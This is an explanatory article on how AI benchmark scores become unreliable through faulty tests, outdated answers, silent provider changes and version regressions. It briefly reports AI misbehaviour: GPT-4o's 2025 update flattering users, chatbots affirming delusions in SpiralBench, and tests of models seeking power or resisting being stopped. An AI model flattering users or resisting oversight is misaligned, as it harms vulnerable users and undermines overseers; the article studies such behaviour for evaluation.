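The old tests had often rejected valid solutions to the first five tasks. On overfull-hbox, the old test had accepted wrong answers because a fault in the environment left nothing to compare them with. The average pass rate over all 28 tasks rose from 35% to 48%, which adds about 4 points to the score on the full benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness gained 12.1 points and rose three places, while the two weakest of the 19 agents scored slightly lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs did little for agents that could rarely solve hard tasks.

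The order of the agents hardly changed after the corrections. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.958. That is reassuring for anyone who used the old leaderboard to choose between agents of clearly different strength. But 61 of the 89 tasks were the same in both versions, so the rankings were bound to be similar, and the result doesn't show whether the old ranking would hold on new tasks.

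A test can also be corrected in more than one way. The Chinese developer Z.ai had released its own repaired version earlier. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai changed the instructions to describe what the test checks, whereas Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. Z.ai's method gives the agent part of the solution, which can make the task easier. Two proper repairs of the same faulty task can therefore differ in difficulty.

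Faulty tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. After its first audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then found that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its advice. The best models had passed 80.3% of the public tasks. Even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions, and memorised details may help models pass others.

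### Why two versions don't belong in one table

Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, which removed eight tasks and repaired 19 others. Of the eight, two had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between current models, two were tasks that models refused to attempt, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The update also gave agents much longer time limits.

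Removing tasks changes scores even if no model changes. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 tasks. The maintainers remove two tasks that both models solve and two that A refuses and B solves. A now has 58 out of 96, or 60.4%, and B has 56 out of 96, or 58.3%. A table with A's new score and B's old one would show them almost level, although A leads on the new version. Subtracting a fixed amount would not make the scores comparable either, because the repairs in version 2.1 changed some agents' scores by 12 points and others' hardly at all.

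The maintainers now use the version number to tell users what to do with old results. An increase in the first number means that the tasks or the agent's environment have changed, so everyone must run their agents again. An increase in the second means that only the marking has changed, so users can have saved attempts marked again instead. An increase in the third means that the changes were of a kind, such as updated documentation, that leaves old scores valid. By this rule, version 2.1 should have been called 3.0, because it changed instructions and environments as well as tests.

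### Tests that change while their files stay the same

The 12 Terminal-Bench tasks that broke after release relied on software packages, websites and other outside services. The maintainers had frozen much of the environment, but the agents had internet access, so a task could still fail when an outside package changed. Rerunning the reference solution is a simple way to find many such faults. If a solution that used to pass now fails, the test has changed. Rerunning worked better than asking cheaper models to inspect the tasks, because the models often disagreed about which tasks had this problem.

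Tests on live websites become outdated faster, and an agent may then fail a task without having made a mistake. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that 47% of the tasks it checked from Mind2Web, an older benchmark for web agents, were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. In *WebFovea* (2026), the reference answers to 13 of 100 public tasks no longer matched the website or used a different definition, and the researchers could not reach 16 sites from their network.

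Teams that repair such a benchmark independently can end up with different tests under the same name. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 websites, and its creators have not actively maintained it. *Back to Basics* (2026) used 536 of the tasks and moved the dates in 64 travel bookings forward by three years. *RMSWeb* (2026) used 588. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), the company Skyvern changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe to require only 4.5 stars or more, which makes a match easier to find. *Back to Basics* states that its scores are not comparable with scores on the full set. *RMSWeb* tested all its models in the same period so that they faced roughly the same websites.

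The stored answers to even simple questions can go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took five popular sets of factual questions published between 2017 and 2023 and picked out those whose answers can change over time, such as which country has the largest population. They then searched the web for the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions differed from what they found. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because about a tenth of the retrieved answers did not properly reflect the evidence. The 64% is for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where random answers would disagree with half of the labels.

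Outdated answers can distort comparisons because they penalise models that know more recent facts, so a newer model could score below an older one. On the changeable questions in Natural Questions, one of the five sets, GPT-4o mini gave the current answer and was marked wrong for it 24% of the time, compared with 10% for Llama 2 7B, an older and weaker model.

### When users ask different things

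A test set without errors can also stop resembling what users send. Suppose the shop's model correctly handles 90% of emails about deliveries and returns but 50% of those about repairs. If a fifth of the emails are about repairs, the score is 82%. The shop then starts selling a coffee machine that often breaks, and repairs grow to two fifths of the emails. The model now handles 74% of real emails correctly, but a run on the old test set will still give about 82%.

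If customers ask the same kinds of questions in new proportions, the shop can recalculate its score with new weights instead of adding new items. If they start to send photographs of broken parts, it has to collect and label some of those. Either way, somebody has to read a sample of recent emails to notice the change.

Rebuilding a set from its original source doesn't show how models handle data that has changed over time. Recht and colleagues used photographs from the same period as the original ImageNet because cars and cell phones had changed a lot since. The 11-point drop they found therefore doesn't measure how the models would have done on pictures of newer phones.

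### Do rankings hold up better than scores?

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that the main thing benchmarks offer is rankings, because they hold up surprisingly well on new data while accuracy figures don't. ImageNet supports this, since every model scored lower on the new pictures but the ranking hardly changed. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that is similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

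Hardt doesn't extend the claim to today's language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks. A single ranking that merges results from very different tasks is sensitive to irrelevant changes, and adding a few weak models can even change the order of the top models.

A language model may also rank higher because its training happened to include more material like the test. The ImageNet models had all learned from the same images, but language models learn from different and mostly secret data. To correct for this, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes giving every model the same extra training on a benchmark's task before testing it, and reports that rankings from different benchmarks then agree better. This is a good way to compare what models could learn to do, but it is less useful to the kitchen shop, which will use a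 model as the provider delivers it and benefits from any relevant training the model has already had.

Several recent language-model benchmarks give similar rankings on different items. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of Thai legal questions, the rankings of 13 models on two separate parts of the benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. However, correlations this high are weak evidence about the order of models with similar performance. If the two best of 19 agents swap places and nothing else changes, the Spearman correlation falls only from 1 to 0.998. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026), a study of small text-classification models, found a correlation of 0.98 between public and private scores over 208 entries, but the study's development tests overestimated the private scores by 5.6 to 7.1 points and put two of its training methods in the wrong order.

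Model rankings can change more on small sets of difficult questions. In one MathArena table of 12 models, GLM 4.5 came second on AIME 2025 and ninth on CMIMC. GPT-5 came first on both but sixth on HMMT, another competition. Each contest has 30 or 40 problems. Balunovic and colleagues have each model answer every problem four times, but this doesn't add any new problems.

A ranking is enough to choose between models if the leader is well ahead. It can't show whether even the best model is good enough, so decisions about safety or acceptable error rates need an absolute score. Faulty test items matter more for these decisions. If a test for dangerous hacking skills rejects valid solutions, all models may look safer than they are, even if they are ranked correctly. Contamination would make them look more capable than they are.

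*AusClinBench* shows how to use an absolute threshold with a limited number of items. Before running any model, the researchers set a pass mark of 90% and decided to judge the leading model by its confidence interval. The model passes if the whole interval is above 90% and fails if the whole interval is below. If the interval includes 90%, they must add questions. With all 142 questions and a 95% interval, a model would need at least 135 correct answers (95.1%) to pass and would fail with 120 or fewer (84.5%). More runs on the same questions would not settle a score between these two. The interval is also meaningful only if the questions and answers are sound, which only an audit can check.

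### Switching from an old set to a new one

To follow progress, an evaluator needs a frozen test set, which stays the same so that scores from different dates are comparable. To also learn how well a model handles new cases, the evaluator needs a fresh set, drawn from recent data and kept out of prompt development. *NitiBench+* shows a practical way to prepare for this. It divides its benchmark into a public part, a hidden test and a reserve, and confirms that the first two give similar scores.

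Even the frozen set needs regular checks, because its answers and outside services can change. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, has a policy of checking the relevant web pages by hand at regular intervals, giving every change a new version number and archiving the old versions. *WebFovea* suggests storing a dated screenshot as evidence for each reference answer, which would let a later evaluator see whether the answer was wrong from the start or has become outdated.

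When an evaluator replaces a set because too many of its items are outdated or easy, they should run the same model on both the old and new sets. Suppose the shop's current model scores 82% on the old emails and 77% on a new set, and a candidate to replace it scores 80% on the new set. The candidate is three points ahead on the same emails, though 200 emails may be too few to be sure of such a small lead. If the shop had run the current model only on the old set, the candidate would have seemed two points worse.

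On both ImageNet and Terminal-Bench, the difference between scores on the old and new sets depended on how good the model was, so the shop shouldn't just add five points to every later score to make it comparable with the old ones. The side-by-side run should include a weak model and a strong one as well as the current one, and it should take place within a few days and use pinned versions.

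## Does a model served under one name stay the same?

Most evaluators rent their models and cannot look inside them to check that two runs tested the same one. Pinning a version fixes only the weights. Żatuchin (2026) points out in *The Dice Roll Method* that a provider can still change how it batches requests and the numerical precision of its calculations, among other things.

| What the provider can change | Possible effect on the replies | Does a pinned version prevent it? |
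|---|---|---|
| The model behind an alias | Any, because the weights are different | Yes |
| The serving software | Usually tiny rounding differences, sometimes serious faults | No |
| Numerical precision (calculating with fewer digits is cheaper) | Small errors in the token scores | Only if the provider promises it |
| Hidden instructions placed before the user's text | Different tone, length or format | No |
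| Safety filters | More or fewer refusals, or a reply from another model | No |
| Default reasoning effort, meaning how much the model works through before it answers | Different accuracy and length | No, but the evaluator can often set it |

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to changes in served models. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These versions were dated, so the study strictly measured a change between versions. But if an application used an undated model name that was switched from the March version to the June one, its model would have changed while the name stayed the same.

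One task was to decide whether a number is prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. With 1,000 questions, chance can't explain differences that large.

Those figures come from a revised version of the study, in which half the numbers were prime. The first version used 500 numbers, all prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They explained that on a test with only primes, the March version would therefore score nearly 100% and the June version nearly 0%, even if neither could tell primes from composites. When asked about 19,997, the March version listed every divisor it needed to try and then said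 that none of them worked, without doing any division.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behavior had changed, but they found no evidence that it had lost abilities. A model acquires its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Providers then regularly fine-tune it, which is cheaper and affects which abilities it displays in response to a given prompt.

The revised results mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. The June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time, which would score about 50% on a balanced test. The March version scored 84%, better than guessing, probably because many of the composites were easy. Over half of all composites in the range are even, and Chen and colleagues show the March version using that shortcut. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded these easy cases by leaving out numbers with factors below 30. Telling the March version to think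 step by step raised its score from 59.6% to 84.0%. The same instruction didn't help the June version, which ignored it and gave replies averaging four characters, down from 638 in March. A different prompt might have brought the written steps back.

The coding test had a similar problem. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, and these made the programs fail. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text for the revised paper, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. With only 50 problems, that gain is a little under two standard errors, so it may be chance, but it is not a sign of decline.

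Changes in formatting can also make a model seem to improve. GPT-4's score as an agent answering questions from Wikipedia rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In March, its replies often didn't follow the format the agent software required, so the software rejected them even when they contained the right answer.

A change in behavior can still break a product, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. If the kitchen shop's software sends out only replies in a certain format, it won't send a good email that the model writes in another format. Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

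Chen and colleagues also ran the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on 1,506 opinion questions. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of answers changed between the versions. The repeats were needed to estimate how much of that 27% was ordinary variation between runs.

### A reversal behind an alias

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a more worrying change. They studied how chatbots respond to users who are sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. A second model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting user for 20 turns. Graders then record helpful behavior, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and harmful behavior, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

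The benchmark SpiralBench tested OpenAI's alias gpt-5-chat-latest in mid-August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of its conversations in early October. Harmful behavior outweighed helpful behavior by about ten to one in August, but the reverse was clearly true in October.

Chance probably does not explain such a large reversal, although 14 conversations is a small sample. Each reply influences the ones that follow, so one bad start can produce many bad replies. In October, human graders gave average scores of 5.05 for helpful behavior and 1.95 for harmful behavior, a gap of about three standard errors. The paper does not report repeating the test unchanged within either month, so the ordinary variation between runs is unknown.

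The researchers' own software could also have caused the change, because the August data came from SpiralBench's run and the October data from theirs. But GPT-4o, tested through its own alias, behaved about the same in both months, and a change in the software, the simulated user or the grader would probably have affected it as well.

OpenAI most likely pointed the alias at a different model. This would be normal, since according to its documentation the alias always refers to the GPT-5 version currently used in ChatGPT. The result from Kirgis and colleagues shows that a safety score for an alias can be badly out of date after two months. It does not apply to pinned versions, so their conclusion that such changes make safety benchmarking practically useless goes too far.

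An alias may also behave differently from the product it is supposed to represent. GPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behavior through the API but 7.4 on the ChatGPT website. Kirgis and colleagues list possible reasons, including hidden instructions, safety filters, numerical precision and access to tools. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations to another model, and nothing indicated that the API did the same.

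### Two changes behind pinned versions

Pinning a model version should rule out new weights, so changes in a pinned model's behavior are harder to explain. Huang (2026) reports such a change in the supplement to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a study of how models answer questions about moral dilemmas. Huang tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 under the same identifier and with reasoning effort set to "low". The model reasoned before answering in 59% of the repeats in June and in none of them in August.

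Chance is again an unlikely explanation, because if each repeat had a 59% chance of including reasoning, ten in a row without any would happen about once in 7,000 tries. But the weights need not have changed. "Low" is a request that the provider's software has to interpret, and a change in that interpretation would be enough to explain the result. When Huang specified the configuration differently, the model reasoned every time, so it had not lost the ability.

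The researcher's software needs checking too. Part of this case study used command-line programs, which add their own text to every request. Even at its minimum setting, Anthropic's program added about 500 characters. Huang therefore tried to separate the program's effect from that of time by measuring the model's tendency to choose the first option listed. On a scale from −1 to 1, this tendency changed by −0.091 over time. The program and a few days' difference between the tests together accounted for +0.034, which was not distinguishable from zero.

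Huang also provides some evidence of stability. Identical prompts sent again after two to four weeks got the same answer 97.5% of the time from Claude Haiku 4.5, 98.8% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 85.6% from GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's lower agreement is probably ordinary variation. A gradual change in the model should have made agreement fall with time, but it was 82.5% after about three days and 85.7% after about two weeks. Luna's average moral position also hardly changed.

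Liu (2026) makes a stronger claim in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. In the paper's experiment, an agent chooses among 11 approaches to a task, such as working step by step or using analogies. A model grader compares each answer with a baseline answer. If the agent's answer wins, the software raises the weight of the approach used, which makes the agent more likely to choose it again, and if the answer loses, the software lowers the weight.

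Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on text tasks carry over to visual tasks. Let **w**_V be the list of weights after training on visual tasks alone, and **w**_TV the list after training on text and then visual tasks. The size of the effect is

γ = ‖**w**_TV − **w**_V‖ / ‖**w**_V‖,

which is the distance between the two lists relative to the length of the second. With a pinned version of GPT-4o as the grader, eight runs in May 2026 gave an average γ of 1.18, with values from 0.74 to 1.74. Eight runs in June all gave exactly zero. Liu calls a silent update to GPT-4o the only plausible explanation.

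Chance cannot explain the difference, but a technical failure could. On 27 June, Liu ran the same pinned version through a different reseller and found the effect again, at 0.99 in one test and 1.25 in another. If OpenAI had changed the model, it would have had to reverse the change within weeks or apply it to only some customers.

The zeros are also suspiciously exact. Approaches are drawn at random, so two separate training runs should almost never end with identical weights. Even a grader that picked winners at random left the weights clearly unequal in Liu's calibration test. The weights would be identical if the software had never updated them, perhaps because the reseller returned errors or the software could not read the verdicts. Liu had excluded another GPT-4o result, with equal weights and an accuracy of zero, as a data error. Repeating the run eight times doesn't rule out such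 a fault, since it could affect all eight. The saved replies from June, if they exist, could show whether this happened.

A model grader can change in the middle of a run. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a model checked whether 31,980 citations were real. After the first 16,500, it began to put less effort into checking. Among citations with any recorded effort, the share it called fabricated rose from 37% to 52%. The effort later recovered, but the share did not return to its earlier level. The mix of citations was almost the same throughout, so harder material does not explain the change. The records had no timestamps, so it was difficult to link the change to anything the provider did.

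### Faults that providers confirmed

Providers have admitted some silent changes. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic confirmed that three infrastructure faults had made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

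The faults lasted from just over two days to about a month. According to Anthropic's status page, quoted in Willison (2025), one fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and got worse from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. An earlier problem with Opus 4 and 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

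Anthropic also said it took so long to respond because the first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. An outside test could easily have missed the fault as well. Suppose the fault affects 2% of requests and lowers the model's success rate on those from 82% to 40%. The overall score then drops by only about 0.8 points, too little to notice with the kitchen shop's 200 emails. The shop would be more likely to notice a single reply full of strange characters.

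OpenAI deliberately changed GPT-4o in April 2025 but did not intend the result. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the update made the model flatter users so excessively that many found it unusable, and OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. Providers also openly replace models under one name. The fairness audit *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) records that Google did this with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

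### Measuring ordinary variation first

To detect a silent change, an evaluator first needs to know how much results vary when the model has not changed. Kaplan (2026) estimates this variation in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. Kaplan wrote 30 questions to test whether a model seeks more resources or power than it needs, and another 30 to test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question has six wordings. Answers to different wordings of the same question tend to agree, so Kaplan treats each set as 30 independent questions instead of 180 in the statistical analysis. A separate model labels each answer as aligned or not.

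The instrument then has to pass a *null test*, an unchanged repeat whose correct result is known. Kaplan tested 40 configurations of two open models twice each and changed nothing between the two samples, so the true difference was zero. On the self-interest questions, the measured differences averaged 0.6 percentage points, and a typical one was about 3 points in either direction. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which is the 5% expected by chance. If it had excluded zero in ten cases, the intervals would have been too narrow and would have produced too many false positives.

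The null test also helps to show how small a change the instrument can detect. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real change. On the self-interest questions, the minimum was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, which gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time. With reasoning off, or with Llama 3.1 8B, answers varied more and the minimum was 6.5 to 11 points. Halving the minimum requires four times as many questions. A better grader would help little, because most of the noise came from the models under test.

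Kaplan then created changes of known strength by fine-tuning the models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score barely moved until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same models' scores fell by 5 points when 25% were harmful and by 30 points when 75% were. A test with reasoning on would therefore have missed a large change, so it is especially important to record the reasoning setting. If a provider lowers the default effort, as may have happened in Huang's case, the model may start to behave in ways that earlier tests never showed. Because Kaplan changed the models deliberately, the study can't show how often providers' own updates have such effects.

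Two runs within the same hour can differ less than runs usually do. Kaplan controlled the model, but the model's scores still differed by up to about 3 points between servers. A customer of a hosted model should therefore spread the first few runs over several days and times of day.

The requests also have to stay identical, including the order of the items. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots for the same political judgments every day in autumn 2026. Scores differed more between days than within a day, and the study concludes that the likely cause was the order of the items, which had also changed from day to day, rather than drift. Tiny edits can have a similar effect. In Nicholson's experiment, replacing a few words with synonyms raised the share of distinct replies from GPT-4o mini from 24% to 57% at temperature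 zero. A harness that inserts today's date into the prompt could therefore make the model appear to have changed.

### Setting an alarm

The kitchen shop can now choose an alarm threshold. Its score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between unchanged runs. If it averages five runs as a baseline and compares one new run with them each month, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.3 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 1.4 points. With a threshold of two standard deviations, 2.8 points, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is roughly 40%. At three standard deviations, 4.3 points, it is about 3%, but the shop would notice a real drop of 4.3 points only half the time at any one check. It could instead use the lower threshold and repeat the run immediately whenever the alarm goes off.

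The shop should track more than its average score. On Chen and colleagues' medical exam questions, GPT-4's score fell by only about 4 points, but 12% of its answers changed. If 7% of the shop's outcomes normally change but 15% change one month, something has probably happened, even if the score is still 82%. The shop can also easily record the length of replies, the number of refusals and the share of answers with reasoning. In the GPT-4 and Sonnet 4.6 cases, length and reasoning were very clear signals of change.

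*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores over several months and found that they moved in steps. On a reading test, for example, the score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. Scores then stayed fairly stable until another change between June and July. A step that lasts suggests an update, because random variation would go up and down from one month to the next.

Żatuchin recommends comparing the whole distribution of results from two periods. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by finding the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For reply length, this is the largest difference between the periods in the share of replies shorter than any given length. The test can detect that some replies have become much shorter and others much longer, even if the average length is the same. The evaluator still has to choose the right data. Żatuchin later corrected the paper because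 its test for drift in brand recommendations had used a field that counted how often the word "Research" appeared.

When an alarm goes off, the shop should first look for errors and empty or cut-off replies. It can then regrade the saved baseline replies with the same grader to see whether the grader has changed. A second model run through the same harness can serve as a comparison, as GPT-4o did for Kirgis and colleagues. If only the first model has changed, the provider's release notes and status page may explain why. Often they won't, and the shop won't know which part of the provider's system changed the replies.

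Scheduled tests can also miss short faults. A monthly run that takes an hour would have had about an 8% chance of falling within the 56.5 hours when Opus was affected, and a weekly run about a 34% chance. The shop would be more likely to catch such a problem by reading a few of its live replies every day and taking customers' complaints seriously.

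## Which results carry over to a new model version?

When a provider announces a new version, evaluators at least know that their old results may no longer hold. The provider usually reports higher average scores, but the new version may still fail at some tasks the old one could do.

### Thirty items gained, twenty lost

Suppose the old version passes 350 of 500 items and the new one passes 360, so the score rises from 70% to 72%. The new version may have passed 30 items that the old one failed, and failed 20 that the old one passed. Those 20 items are *regressions* (sometimes called "negative flips"). They make up 4% of all items and 5.7% of the items that the old version passed. If all 20 are refund emails, a shop that upgrades for the higher score will handle those emails worse than before.

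Some of the 20 losses may be noise. When the kitchen shop repeated its evaluation with nothing changed, 7% of outcomes differed. At that rate, 35 of 500 items would change, about half of them for the worse. The overall gain is uncertain too. If each of the 50 changed items were equally likely to improve or worsen, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about one time in five.

Sampling several answers to each item helps separate real changes from noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) had small open models answer each of 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark ten times. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall, but by Cacioli's criterion it was reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%.

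The criterion comes from clinical psychology and divides each change by a standard error that is the same for every question. In practice, any change of at least two correct answers out of ten counts, which is lenient. If a model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers would differ by at least that much about half the time even if the model stayed the same. But 84% of the changes were of at least four answers, and the median was nine, so most were probably real.

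Comparing single runs was less accurate. Cacioli also compared one run of Llama 3 with one run of Llama 3.1, both at temperature zero. This comparison missed 42% of the questions that had changed by the ten-answer criterion, and a quarter of the flips it found were on questions that were unchanged by that criterion.

The number of regressions also depends on the task. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested successive versions of several small open models. On 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 but got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Gemma 2 gained 14.2 points but lost a quarter of its predecessor's correct answers. The models had to choose an option without reasoning first, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses by the older version.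 On the school maths problems of GSM8K, where the models wrote out their working, Qwen3 lost only 31 of Qwen2.5's 1,196 correct answers.

### Can anyone predict the regressions?

If evaluators could predict which items a new version will get wrong, they could check only those. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs, including low confidence in the new model's answer and large differences between the probabilities the two versions assign to the same text. They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that an item that regressed ranks as riskier than one that did not.

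On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old version had answered correctly. But selecting those questions requires knowing the correct answers. Over all questions, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.63 (guessing would give 0.5). On harder maths and on code, comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often. No signal was best for every task or every version change, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

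The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This can repair regressions, but it also loses answers that only the new version gets right. In three cases selected after seeing the results, comparing the versions' probabilities raised accuracy by 1.8 points (about three programming tasks) in one, left it unchanged in another and lowered it by 0.3 points in the third.

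All of these models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and worked without a separate reasoning phase, so the signals might do better on larger models. But customers of a hosted model usually can't see the internal data that many of the signals require. Comparing two versions also means running both. An evaluator who already has a marked test set can simply run the new version on it and see which items fail.

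### Prompts that stop working

People often adjust a prompt until it works well with one version, and the next version may respond to it differently. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each. Functions for logins and database queries kept working, but tasks that required an exact output format often went wrong. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of the requested Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata.

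This evidence is weak. Chishti and colleagues ran the prompts by hand on Claude's website and did not report how often each failure occurred. The seven models differed in size as well as age. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a hint of an unannounced change, but with so few runs it may have been ordinary variation. Their advice is still sensible. They suggest setting a separate pass mark for each kind of risk, such as 100% valid output where another program has to read it, so that gains elsewhere can't hide a failure.

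A larger study shows that the same upgrade can improve results with one prompt and worsen them with another. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models mark passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to search queries. One prompt asked for the mark directly. The other asked the model to rate how well the passage answered a list of questions, and software calculated the mark from those ratings. On one of the two data sets, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with human marks from 56% to 36% under the direct prompt but raised it from 39% to 45% under the question-based prompt.

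Across both data sets, 28.0% of all marks under the direct prompt went from right to wrong, nearly half of those that GPT-4o mini had got right. The share was much lower for small updates. It was 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, and 5.7% from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite, even though overall agreement rose with the Flash Lite update.

### Twenty models review the same papers

For *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Jizhou Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review submissions to ICLR 2027. The models reviewed them in November 2026, before the conference had made its decisions. Each model received the same prompt and the official review form, and rated the same 24 papers from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counted a 3 or 4 as favoring acceptance, and tested two pairs of model versions on more papers.

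Claude Opus 4.6, from February, placed 62% of 183 randomly drawn submissions on the accept side, while Opus 5.5, from September, placed 10% there. Between the two versions, 95 papers moved off the accept side and none moved onto it. On 60 submissions, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and again no paper moved onto the accept side. When the same model rated the 24 common papers again with nothing changed, between zero and five papers switched sides, depending on the model. About 24% of the ratings in all the conference's initial human reviews were on the accept side, so the older versions were much more generous than the human reviewers and the newer ones were somewhat stricter.

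Even when the prompt said that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 placed 92% of the common papers on the accept side and Opus 5.5 placed 12%. The models also used hardly any of the scale, giving a 2 or a 3 in 473 of their 475 reviews. A small change in strictness can therefore move many papers between accept and reject.

Not every version change had a large effect. The next table compares versions on the common papers.

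| Earlier version | Later version | Change in accept share (points) | Papers moving down | Papers moving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | −36 | 8 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | +8 | 1 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | −38 | 9 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | −4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | +12 | 1 | 4 |
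| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | −25 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | −46 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Carbon | −71 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | −71 | 17 | 0 |

In five of the eleven comparisons, the share of papers placed on the accept side changed by 12 points or less. This is evidence that not every update changes the verdicts. However, neither Luna version placed any papers on the accept side, and both Terra versions placed only 8% there, so their shares had little or no room to fall. With only 24 papers, a moderate change could also go unnoticed. For example, the 95% interval for the change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 runs from −8 to +25 points.

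### Order and level

After each review, the model also estimated the paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 further papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, although the shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Repeat runs of the same version had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 on the common papers, so changing the version affected the ranking somewhat, but much less than it affected the share accepted.

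A relative cut-off carried over better than a fixed one. When each Opus version selected its own top 30%, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their ratings. The relative cut-off did not clearly bring either version closer to the human reviewers.

The Luna models show the opposite pattern. Their accept share stayed at zero, but the correlation between the two versions' percentiles was only 0.10, compared with 0.40 for Terra. An evaluator who checked only the accept share would have seen no change.

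### Harsher critiques or harsher marks?

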